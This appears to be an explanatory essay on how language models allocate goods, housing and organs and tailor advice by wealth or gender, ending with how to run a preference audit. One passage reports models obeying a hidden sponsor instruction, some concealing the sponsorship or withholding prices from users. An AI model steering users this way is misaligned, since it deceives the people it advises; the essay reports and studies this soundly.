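Ben values his desk at $5 less than Ana and Cara each value their own goods, so giving him all the money, which is $5, makes everyone equally well off. But Cara would still prefer Ana's bike, which she values at $50, to her own radio, which she values at $45. Giving Cara the $5 instead removes her envy. The total-welfare rule gives her the bike as well as the radio, because the bike is worth $5 more to her than to Ana. This raises the total from $135 to $140 but leaves Ana with almost nothing.

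Equitability and maximin lead to the same allocation here, but they don't always. In a problem with two people and three goods, the only perfectly equal allocation gives each person $35 of value and throws one good away. Equitability selects that allocation, while maximin selects one that gives them $45 and $65, which is better for both. None of the five rules accounts for why a person values something, so a charity that wants to favour whoever has no other transport has to add that criterion itself.

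### Composing an allocation and choosing one

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, used both of these problems, with unnamed goods and people. Most of their problems came from a 2007 experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, which used ten problems with three to six goods each. Three included money, and in two the decision-maker was also a recipient. Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem, and compared their answers with the human subjects'.

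In the three-person problem above, 55.1% of people gave everyone $45. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and Claude and Llama never. In another problem, where the perfectly equal allocation met none of the other standards, 32.6% of people still chose it. GPT-4o chose it in one answer in 100, and the other models never did. Across all the problems, the models more often proposed allocations that were envy-free or economically efficient, even when these left people with very different amounts. Claude's answers were envy-free 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people.

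The models were particularly bad at using money to make up for unequal shares of goods. Hosseini and Khanna wrote further problems in which one division of the goods and money was equal, envy-free and best for total welfare. GPT-4o often found it, but the other three rarely did. When everyone valued the goods identically, those three split the money equally. Suppose two people both value a bike at $60 and a desk at $40, and there is $20 to share. If one gets the bike and the other gets the desk, giving them $10 each leaves one with $70 and the other with $50, whereas giving all $20 to the person with the desk leaves both with $60.

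The results changed sharply when the models chose from a menu of four or five allocations, mostly taken from the most popular human answers. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal option more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. GPT-4o chose the equal allocation more than 80% of the time in the problem where it had composed that allocation once in 100 attempts. Gemini and Llama picked the equal option less than 2% of the time, compared with the 20% or more that random choice would produce.

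For GPT-4o and Claude, the main obstacle therefore seems to have been finding the equal allocation. The models' explanations support this, because they describe giving each good in turn to whoever values it most, which seldom produces equality. This doesn't explain the results for Gemini and Llama, which passed over the equal allocation even when it was offered as an option. Telling a model that it cared about minimising inequality also did little to help when it had to compose its own allocation. GPT-4o then minimised inequality about 17% of the time, and the other models almost never did.

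A charity could avoid much of this by having ordinary software list the possible allocations and mark which rules each one satisfies. There are only 27 ways to hand out all three goods among three people. The charity would still have to choose the rule, since the menu experiment shows that models from different developers would choose differently.

### Why equal splits in dictator games prove little

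Many models give away about half the pot in dictator games, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with their tolerance of inequality here. When two people divide a sum that both value equally, a half share satisfies equal shares, equitability, envy-freeness and maximin, and total welfare is the same however they divide it, so giving half doesn't show which rule a model is using. The rules can be told apart only when people value things differently, and then a model that habitually divides the money by the number of people may not produce an equal outcome.

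Hosseini and Khanna tested models from 2024. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, but as recipients. In a typical question, four pirates share a treasure worth $236 to the model. The model receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to it and has to say whether its share is acceptable. The models answered the same sequences of questions as 150 people and matched their individual answers between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, at 61%, did worse than the much smaller Phi-4. No model could have reached 100%, because people also disagree with one another.

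The models were much more likely than people to call an envy-free allocation fair. They almost never accepted a swap that made another pirate better off but left themselves worse off, though some people did. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for generosity, and suggests that the equal split in a dictator game depends heavily on the form of the question. The study doesn't show how the same models would divide a treasure among others.

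### Distributing work among unequal recipients

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 recipients. Each task was treated as a job opportunity that benefits whoever receives it. The recipients were smaller language models of very different ability, so sending the work to the best ones raised output but left the rest with little. The experiment had 63 sequences of 50 tasks each.

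Shi and colleagues calculated an equality score by subtracting the Gini coefficient from 1. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. If one of two recipients gets eight tasks and the other gets two, the Gini coefficient is 0.3 and the equality score is 0.7. Efficiency was the number of tasks solved relative to their cost, and the overall score was equality times efficiency. They also scored some simple rules that need no language model.

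| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Whoever has performed best so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice, and none matched the rule of giving the next task to whoever has had the fewest. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, meaning they put total output ahead of equality. The efficiency figures make this doubtful. The most efficient model reached 69.46, little more than half of what the performance rule achieved, so the models gave up much equality without getting the output a utilitarian would want in return.

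Part of the reason may be that some models relied on reputation. Each recipient had a public rating, and models that rank highly as chat assistants tended to follow these ratings even when recipients' results didn't justify them. The models also saw only the last three rounds, which may have made it harder to learn who was performing well.

Small changes to the instructions shifted the allocations. When DeepSeek-V3 had to give a one-sentence explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. In a test of ten models, threatening penalties for inequality or promising rewards for equal distribution raised equality by an average of 0.08 and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value had less than half that effect on equality. These messages were in the system prompt, but an applicant could put similar words in a letter, so a public body should check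 whether this changes its model's allocations.

The experiment had no human allocators for comparison, and nobody's livelihood depended on the outcome. The leaderboard gives one average per model, so it can't show whether a model would give the work to the same recipients in a repeat run.

### Ranking households for housing

In American homelessness services, caseworkers decide who gets scarce long-term housing, guided by scores from a questionnaire. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) tested models on real records from St. Louis. The records were confidential, so the researchers used two small models they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, and software combined its choices into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the whole process.

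The table shows the correlation between each model's two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

| Group | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the top of one run's list could easily be far down the other's. Some of this difference may arise because the two runs compared different pairs. But the models also seemed to rely on different answers in each run, and even on whether a household had left a question blank.

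The rankings barely correlated with the official vulnerability scores (−0.20 to 0.22). This may be partly because the prompt mentioned need and limited resources but contained no instruction to put the most vulnerable first.

Pokharel and colleagues also compared the rankings with the support households actually received. They calculated the chance that a household that received intensive housing support ranked above one that didn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. For single adults, the main official score reached 69% and Llama about 62%. For families and young people, every model and official score fell between 51% and 57%. Caseworkers use their own judgement and can only offer housing that is available, so even a good ranking wouldn't predict their decisions perfectly. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the models captured the caseworkers' expertise.

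Larger models were steadier on a simpler task. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of households described in short tables, and asked which household in each pair should get the more intensive support. The models usually gave the same answer in all ten runs of a pair. When shown only a prediction of which household was likely to become homeless again, GPT-3.5 favoured the household at higher risk, a policy of helping whoever is in most danger, while the other seven favoured the one at lower risk, a policy of helping whoever is most likely to succeed. A city could therefore reverse its policy by changing models, without a vote. In an earlier experiment, people without relevant expertise had split between the same two policies.

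The follow-up study *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) separated two kinds of inconsistency by counting how often a model's choices formed a circle within one run (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and measuring how much its rankings differed between runs. A method that shuffles the households and then follows that order perfectly makes no circular choices but produces a new ranking each run. Another method could produce the same ranking each run despite making circular choices.

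With many households, the researchers' consistency score is approximately 1 − 4r, where r is the share of groups of three that form a circle. Tossing a coin for every pair makes about a quarter of the groups circular, which gives a score of about 0. If 5% are circular, the score is 0.8. The tests, again with small models, covered the St. Louis households and a sample of emergency patients. Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets. Qwen 2.5 7B had the most stable rankings but usually the most circles. Collecting more comparisons made the rankings more stable but left the share of circles about the same. An organization that checks only whether two rankings agree could therefore miss circles in the model's choices.

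### Choosing between patients

Models look far more consistent when each case has only a few facts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Human subjects went against the majority choice in 17.3% of answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models with reported figures.

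The models usually agreed with the majority of people when one patient had every advantage, but often disagreed when each patient had some advantages. In a version that described patients' general health instead of their dependents, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other facts. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People also generally favoured the younger patient, but could favour an older one if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, which people did fairly often.

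Fine-tuning on human decisions brought models' choices closer to people's. The share of choices between two patients that Alibaba's Qwen-3-14B predicted correctly rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as for a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When the training data included decisions to flip a coin, the fine-tuned models learned to flip coins too, but mostly in cases where people had chosen a patient.

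In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used American transplant records to build 20 problems, each with one kidney and 15 medically suitable candidates. They shuffled the candidates three times and, for each order, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro five times to choose a recipient or rank the candidates. GPT-4o's rankings varied the most.

When Murray and colleagues hid height, weight and blood type, GPT-4o and Claude chose a disproportionate number of women, and Gemini a disproportionate number of men. Adding the medical facts brought the choices closer to proportional. Without those facts, Gemini picked fewer Black candidates when asked for a single choice but ranked more of them highly when asked to order the whole list. The candidates also differed in waiting time and distance from the donor, so these results don't prove that sex or ethnicity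 caused the choices. The researchers compared the choices with each group's share of the candidates and didn't test whether the models agreed with the real allocations.

A stricter test changes one fact and keeps the rest. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on newer models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Person A had an 85% chance of successful treatment and Person B an 82.5% chance. Each stood to gain about 20 years of healthy life, so the expected benefits were 17 and 16.5 years. After the model divided its recommendation between them, the researchers asked again with one extra sentence, for example that A was male and B female, or that B came from a lower-income background. They instructed the model to focus on clinical factors.

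The researchers asked the second question both in the same conversation as the first and in a new one. The effect of the extra sentence differed significantly between the two in 16 of 32 combinations of model and attribute. In 11 of these, the model moved further towards Person B in the continued conversation, and in the other five it moved further in the new one. A patient's priority could thus depend on whether a nurse entered the patient's background at the start or added it later. The measured shifts in the recommendation were often too small to change who came first, and the study had no clinicians for comparison.

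### When like cases get different answers

Group averages can completely hide unstable choices between individuals. Suppose 100 women and 100 men with the same needs apply for 100 places, and a model selects 50 of each. The acceptance rates are equal, so comparing the groups would reveal no problem. But if the model would select a different 50 women after someone reordered the files, the women it rejected lost their places because of the file order, which is not a defensible reason.

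Drawing lots between equal cases can be fair, as long as the responsible body chooses to do it and gives everyone the same chance. An inconsistent model also leaves the choice to chance, but nobody has announced this, and the chances may not be equal. For example, it might accept the first of two identical files 60% of the time. It will also usually give a reason for its choice, which makes a chance result look like a judgement about the applicant. Pokharel and colleagues point out that consistent treatment is a basic part of fair procedure, and that a system can be inconsistent while satisfying the usual measures of fairness between groups.

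Testers can use matched pairs to look for unequal treatment. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) describes a simulated emergency in which every patient has a twin with the same injuries and story but one different demographic attribute. Any consistent difference in treatment must come from that attribute. Deleting names and demographic labels is a weaker safeguard. According to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), earlier work found that other details in clinical notes can trigger bias in emergency triage even without explicit labels.

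### When many institutions share a model

Perfect consistency would cause a different problem when several institutions use the same model. Suppose three clinics each wrongly refuse 20% of suitable patients. If their staff make unrelated mistakes, a suitable patient has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, chance of being refused by all three. If the clinics all use one model that always makes the same mistakes, the chance is 20%. No clinic would notice the difference in its own records, because its error rate is the same in both cases.

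*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different social or demographic labels but the same clinical facts. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income. All nine models showed these patterns, so choosing different suppliers may not help much to avoid them.

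Shared errors needn't involve demographics. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that models did better at emergency triage than older machine-learning methods but tended to avoid assigning the highest level of urgency. If many hospitals used a model with this tendency, the sickest patients could wait longer in all of them. Reducing one of the two harms can also worsen the other, because a model that gives the same answer every time treats like cases alike but gives a wrongly rejected applicant no second chance. An appeal therefore needs a person or a method that doesn't rely on the same model.

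### Are people any better?

Defenders of these systems can reply, with good evidence, that human allocators are inconsistent too. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that earlier studies of kidney allocation found substantial diversity and instability in individual people's choices. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) reports growing evidence of demographic bias in human emergency triage, despite hospitals' standardised procedures. Critics have faulted the main housing questionnaire in St. Louis for racial bias and for predicting outcomes poorly.

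Because people are inconsistent too, inconsistency alone is a poor reason to reject a model. Models are also easier to test, since a tester can give one the same file 100 times without earlier answers affecting later ones. But the evidence doesn't show that models are more consistent than the professionals they would assist or replace. The 17.3% of human kidney choices that went against the majority mostly reflects disagreement between people, whereas the models' lower figures come from asking the same model repeatedly. The housing studies didn't ask caseworkers to rank the same households twice either, so they can't show whether a caseworker's repeated rankings would have matched each other more closely than Llama's did.

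## Advising individuals

An adviser can make much of a decision that is formally the user's. Suppose the bike seller, who is moving abroad on Friday, asks an assistant to find her a flight. It finds one with a stop for $180, a direct one for $240 and a business-class seat for $610. It shows her only the last two and describes the direct flight as good value. Everything it tells her is true, but by leaving out the $180 flight it has decided for her that avoiding a stop is worth $60. Putting that flight at the bottom of a long list could have much the same effect.

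Operators sometimes ask models to favour a sponsor. SoylentNews describes an experiment in which Wu, Liu and colleagues gave 23 models a choice between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $699. A system prompt, which users would not see, told the models to favour the sponsor. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in only 28% of cases, but whenever it did, it concealed the sponsorship. Qwen 3 Next sometimes withheld prices when the comparison made the sponsored flight look bad. In a second experiment, models favoured expensive options without any such instruction.

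### Steering by inferred wealth

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 13 models to recommend flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. Each category had 200 options with fixed prices. The users were 32 fictional people, all called Alex, one for each combination of five attributes: rich or poor, senior or junior job, good or bad health, stable or disrupted life, and expensive or cheap neighbourhood.

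In some runs, the models could look up these attributes with a tool, and in others they could infer them from the user's emails. Each model recommended five options, and the researchers compared the average price for the 16 wealthy profiles with that for the 16 poor ones. Every profile made 20 requests in each of 13 conditions, which differed in how much personal information the model could access. Across 13 models and three kinds of purchase, this came to 324,480 runs, and a small control group without personal information brought the total to about 325,000.

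Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with reliable data. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect, with gaps of $198 for flights and $284 a month (about $3,400 a year) for insurance.

### Asking for the cheapest flight

Some users asked only for a flight, while others asked for the cheapest flight, the most comfortable one or one under $200. Asking for the cheapest flight is a simple test of steerability, because the cheapest flight is the same for everyone, so rich and poor users should get the same recommendation.

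The table compares the gap under that request with the average gap under the other three. That average can be calculated from each model's overall average if both published figures come from the runs with full profiles. The last column shows the steerability score described earlier, with a target gap of zero.

| Model | Average gap, other three requests | Gap when the user wants the cheapest | Steerability |
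|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about $257 | $20 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | about $136 | $21 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about $167 | $208 | −0.25 |

When users wanted the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. The cheapest flight cost $91. An average of five flights has to be somewhat higher than $91, but this can't explain why the average depended on the user's wealth. The models rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else.

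A price limit worked better than the word "cheapest", bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to the user's apparent budget, which it can't do with a number. A limit is useful to the user whatever the reason, but it also restricts the range of prices. With every flight between $91 and $200, the gap could not have exceeded $109 even if the models had still recommended the most expensive flights to wealthy users.

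### Hiding personal data

The researchers also blocked one attribute at a time. The table shows how much more the flights recommended to wealthy users cost on average, across all four requests.

| Model | Full profile | Job hidden | Finances hidden | Two emails | Whole inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $224 | $4 | $248 | $59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $197 | $17 | $175 | $91 |
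| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $220 | $1 | $220 | $55 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $117 | −$11 | $68 | $23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $123 | −$1 | $149 | $41 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $25 | −$2 | $13 | $5 |

Hiding the user's job usually widened the gap. For insurance, it raised GPT-5.5's gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. A likely reason is that the models form a general impression of the user, and each extra fact dilutes the effect of the others. Suppose a model scores each of a profile's five attributes as one if it suggests wealth and zero if it doesn't, then averages the scores. A rich user and an otherwise identical poor one differ by a fifth of a point. Hiding their jobs leaves four attributes, so the difference grows by 25%, to a quarter of a point.

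The email results fit this explanation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two of the ten emails, it opened both financial ones in 97% of runs, and the gap was nearly twice as large as with the whole inbox. Limiting how much an assistant can read may therefore widen the gap if the assistant chooses what to read.

Hiding the user's finances almost eliminated the gap, but the design of the experiment made this result nearly inevitable. Each rich profile was paired with a poor one that had the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood. Once the researchers hid the finances, the model received identical information about both profiles, so its recommendations could differ only by chance. Outside the experiment, people's jobs and addresses reveal a good deal about their income. A travel company that hid its customers' bank balances but let its agent read their job titles should therefore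 expect some of the gap to remain.

The column for hidden finances also shows roughly how large a gap can arise by chance. The gaps there ranged from −$11 to $17 across the 13 models, so the $20 gaps that remained when users asked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for the cheapest flight could be partly noise.

A model can also read financial data and barely act on it. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs with the full profile, yet its gap for flights was only $13. Because it is a small model, the small gap may reflect limited ability more than good judgement.

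The profiles were more extreme than those of most real users. One email to a rich user reported $847,000 in capital gains, while the matching email to a poor user reported $31,400 in wages. The researchers used invented inventories and single requests, so users had no chance to object and ask again. They did not measure whether anyone was worse off. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* adds that the preprint has not been peer reviewed and that, according to OpenAI, the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

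### Is it wrong to tailor advice to wealth?

If a user asks for the cheapest option, a model is clearly wrong to recommend a more expensive one because she can afford it. It is harder to say whether that recommendation is wrong when the user hasn't mentioned price.

There is a reasonable argument for tailoring advice to a user's apparent income. If a direct flight costs $150 more and saves three hours, it makes sense for someone who values her time at more than $50 an hour, which is probably true of an executive but not of a shop assistant earning $15 an hour. A good human travel agent would take this into account without asking about their incomes. In Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment with sponsored flights, models recommended the sponsor to 64.1% of users who seemed to have high incomes and to 48.6% of the others. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked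 $1,500 Sponsored Flights* replies that the more expensive flight is sometimes better, and that wealthier travellers may be more willing to pay for a better airline. Priyanshu and colleagues also concede that higher-income users might prefer the more expensive options.

However, wealth is a poor guide to taste. Some people have savings because they take the flight with a stop. The user may also have connected her inbox so that the assistant could find messages, without expecting a tax email to affect which fares she was shown. Wrongly assuming that she wants a cheap flight is also easier to correct than the opposite mistake, because someone who sees a $91 flight and wants more comfort will ask for it, but someone who sees only expensive flights may not find out about the cheap one.

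The models also tailored their recommendations unevenly. When they had personal information, they recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor users than when they knew nothing about the user. The insurance they recommended cost $172 a month more for wealthy users but only $14 a month less for poor users, a reduction that could be due to chance. If the models were simply matching each user's budget, one might expect larger reductions for poor users.

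The models' insurance advice is also open to doubt. They tended to recommend plans with lower deductibles to wealthy users, who would then pay less of each medical bill themselves. But a wealthy person can pay a $6,000 bill from savings, whereas the same bill could ruin someone who lives from one payday to the next. A poor user has less money for premiums but needs protection more, and an adviser can't tell from her bank statement how she would weigh one against the other.

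Tailoring is therefore easiest to defend when the user can see it and reverse it. An assistant might show the cheapest suitable flight first, then add that a direct one costs $60 more. It should also be willing to give its reason. Many users would find "I chose this because your tax return shows capital gains" unacceptable, and an assistant that couldn't state that reason openly shouldn't act on it. Such openness isn't yet standard. According to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the assistant might consider price, availability and reviews against a user's budget, but didn't disclose how much weight each receives.

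### Salary advice for men and women

A user's wealth affects what they can pay, but models also vary their advice with attributes that have no such direct bearing on the decision. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests for help with job negotiations to four models. The candidates had the same qualifications and experience, and only their first names and pronouns indicated their gender.

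Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all recommended higher salary targets to men than to women. The difference was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude. If an employer agreed to both of Claude's targets and gave 3% raises every year, a woman would earn about $182,000 less than a man over ten years. Real losses would presumably be smaller, because few people get exactly what they ask for. The researchers didn't test whether anyone would follow the advice.

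The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. Remote work and parental leave had more than twice the odds of a higher ranking when the candidate was a woman, while stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. In an earlier part of the study, which used open-ended questions, 80% of the references to childcare support appeared in advice to women, although no candidate had mentioned children. This pattern also disadvantages men who want parental leave, since the advice gives them less reason to ask for it.

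Born and colleagues argue that it is statistical discrimination for a model to use a group average to predict what a woman wants when she has said nothing about her own preferences, even if women do value flexible work more than men on average. They also cite evidence that women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms become more similar when the long-term cost in pay is clear. An adviser that puts remote work at the top of a woman's list without mentioning this cost may reinforce the pattern it learned from.

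The names in the main experiment were all stereotypically White, so it can't show how ethnicity affects salary advice.

### Saving and investing

OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about their investments, and it has begun letting some paying users connect their bank accounts, according to The Daily Upside's *ChatGPT Can Now Give Advice By Linking to Clients’ Bank Accounts*. Models differ in their default risk preferences, and their financial advice also depends on who seems to be asking.

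In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave 33 models requests for investment advice that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds, which is $1,800 on a portfolio of $100,000. The gap appeared in models from five developers and persisted in newer models. It shrank but didn't disappear when the request included more information about the investor.

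In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for financial advice, then simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. Requests written by women led to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than those written by men, a difference of 4.1%. Most of the difference came from advice to hold fewer shares.

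Men's requests also mentioned stocks more often, while women's more often mentioned debt and safe deposits. To separate the effect of the request from that of the user's sex, the researchers took requests that didn't reveal the user's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Whatever the label, the recommended share of diversified equity was 0.96 percentage points lower for requests written by women. The label "I am a woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points. About a third of the gap therefore came from the model treating otherwise identical requests differently.

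Racial labels had almost no effect on the recommended investments. Choukhmane and colleagues caution that developers may have trained models to ignore a statement as obvious as "I am Black", and that a name or dialect could still influence the advice.

Their simulation also shows the model applying its own trade-off between saving and spending to everyone. In most respects, following its advice would have improved people's finances, for example by giving almost all of them at least $10,000 in savings by age 30. But the advice was unusually patient, whereas many models made impatient choices in the job-search task. Nearly all the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were at most 4% of a person's savings, which left many people with money they could have spent. A retired couple who want to travel while they are healthy might reasonably prefer to spend faster, and they wouldn't learn from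 a prudent-sounding rule of thumb that they can.

### The paired-profile test

All these studies use some version of a paired-profile test, which works like the matched patients in the triage simulation. The tester sends two requests that differ in one attribute, subtracts one recommended price or salary from the other, and repeats this with many different pairs. The figures below are invented.

| Position | Salary advised to a man | Salary advised to a woman | Difference |
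|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | $82,000 | $80,000 | $2,000 |
| Site engineer | $95,000 | $94,000 | $1,000 |
| Paralegal | $61,000 | $61,500 | −$500 |
| Product manager | $128,000 | $123,000 | $5,000 |
| Training officer | $70,000 | $68,500 | $1,500 |
| Data analyst | $99,000 | $96,000 | $3,000 |

The average difference is $2,000 in favour of men. The tester can check whether chance could explain it with the same kind of sign-flip test that Priyanshu and colleagues used. If the user's sex made no difference, each gap would be equally likely to have a plus or a minus sign. Six gaps have 64 possible combinations of signs, and four of these (6.25%) give an average of at least $2,000 in either direction. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the tester needs more positions before drawing a conclusion. Priyanshu and colleagues had 16 pairs of profiles, which allow 65,536 combinations.

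Each figure should be an average of several answers. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same request five times, the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With that much noise, a tester would need roughly 200 answers for each label to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 1.8 points, and about 2,300 to detect one of 0.54. If someone asks only once as a man and once as a woman, any difference between the two answers will be mostly noise.

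The request should also state every other fact that affects the answer. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), an earlier test of salary advice, specified the city and the year. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) shows the problem with leaving facts out. Mahajan varied the gender, caste and district of fictional Indian users and had GPT-4o, an older model, estimate their wealth before and after its advice. GPT-4o's estimates were higher for men both before and after, so the final gap mixes a guess about starting wealth with a difference in the advice. The wording of the advice did differ, with more about cautious saving for women and more about investing and starting businesses for men.

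A tester should record more than the price. For a shopping assistant, she can note whether the cheapest suitable option appears and how far down the list it is. As in any test of stability, some pairs should differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as two men's names, and others in something that ought to matter, such as a stated budget.

The test can't detect inequality that comes from differences in what users write. In the investment study, differences between what women and men wrote accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, and that part would remain even if the model treated identical requests identically. An adviser can reduce that part by asking everyone the same questions.

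### What to ask before recommending

For a flight, the adviser should ask what the user's maximum price is and how much extra she would pay to avoid a stop or save an hour. The experiment with price limits suggests that a number is better than a word such as "cheap". For health insurance, the adviser should ask how large an unexpected bill the user could pay, which treatment she already needs and what she can afford each month. For an investment, it should ask when she will need the money and what she would do if her savings fell by a third.

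Before a salary negotiation, the adviser can show every candidate the same list of terms, including equity, relocation, leave and remote work, and let the candidate rank them. It should base the salary target on the job, the location and the candidate's experience. If a candidate wants flexible hours, the adviser should explain, to men and women alike, how they might reduce pay or the chance of promotion.

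An assistant with access to an inbox or a bank account should also ask whether it may use that access for this decision. Permission to read a bank statement for budgeting doesn't obviously extend to choosing a flight.

Too many questions would make the assistant tiresome, so it should ask only those whose answers could change its recommendation. If the bike seller's $180 flight were direct and left at a convenient time, the assistant could recommend it without asking. But the flight has a stop, so the assistant should ask whether she would pay $60 more to avoid one.

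## Running a preference audit

A preference audit is a planned set of tests that measures a system's preferences, checks whether they are stable and compares them with a stated target. Suppose a foundation gives $5,000 grants to community projects and receives more good applications than it can fund. It plans to use an agent called Larch, which reads two applications at a time and picks the more deserving one. Software combines these choices into a ranking, and a committee funds the projects at the top. Larch and all its results below are invented.

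The foundation's staff score applications on need, reach and readiness, weighted equally, and draw lots to break ties. Larch will read the applications without seeing any scores. When two applications are close, it could favour one kind of project even though nobody decided that it should.

### Writing the target and fixing the conditions

The foundation should write down its targets before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose ones that Larch already meets. When two applications tie on the staff's scores, each should win 50% of the time, with anything from 40% to 60% acceptable. If two applications differ only in the applicant's name, their winning rates should be within 5 percentage points of each other. An application that is better on every criterion should win at least 95% of the time. This last target is needed because choosing at random would meet the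 other two.

The foundation also has to specify the system to which the results will apply. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, call this the deployment envelope, which includes the model version, system prompt, tools, domain and decision rights. Larch's envelope is one dated version of a model, the foundation's instructions, no web search, community grants of up to $5,000, and the right to rank applications but not to award money. The envelope should also include how much Larch reasons before answering, since this can change the result completely.

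### Building the test cases

Most test cases should come from the real work. The auditor can take last year's applications, with permission, change the identifying details and have staff score them until there are enough tied pairs. Dictator games and similar experiments are also useful because their payoffs are exact and researchers have human results for comparison. But models' choices vary so much between settings that a pass in a game shouldn't count as a pass on grants.

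For each trade-off, the auditor writes 40 versions of a tied pair. The scores stay the same, while the wording, order, kind of project and form of the request change. For example, some staff will tell Larch to choose, and others will ask it for advice. The auditor writes another 80 versions of each pair and hides them from whoever adjusts Larch. In separate sets of applications, the auditor changes only the applicant's name, as in the paired-profile test, or makes one application clearly better.

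### How many answers an audit needs

To estimate a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

independent answers. For a share near one half and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385. A share near 90% needs only 139.

A comparison between two profiles needs many more answers, because both shares are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number for each profile is

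n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If one set of names wins 50% of the time and the other 55%, the audit needs 7.85 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 1,560, answers for each set. With a 10-point gap, it would need only about 385 for each.

The margin of error must also be well below the tolerance. If the foundation tolerated only 5 points either side of 50%, an estimate with a 5-point margin of error could pass only if it were exactly 50%.

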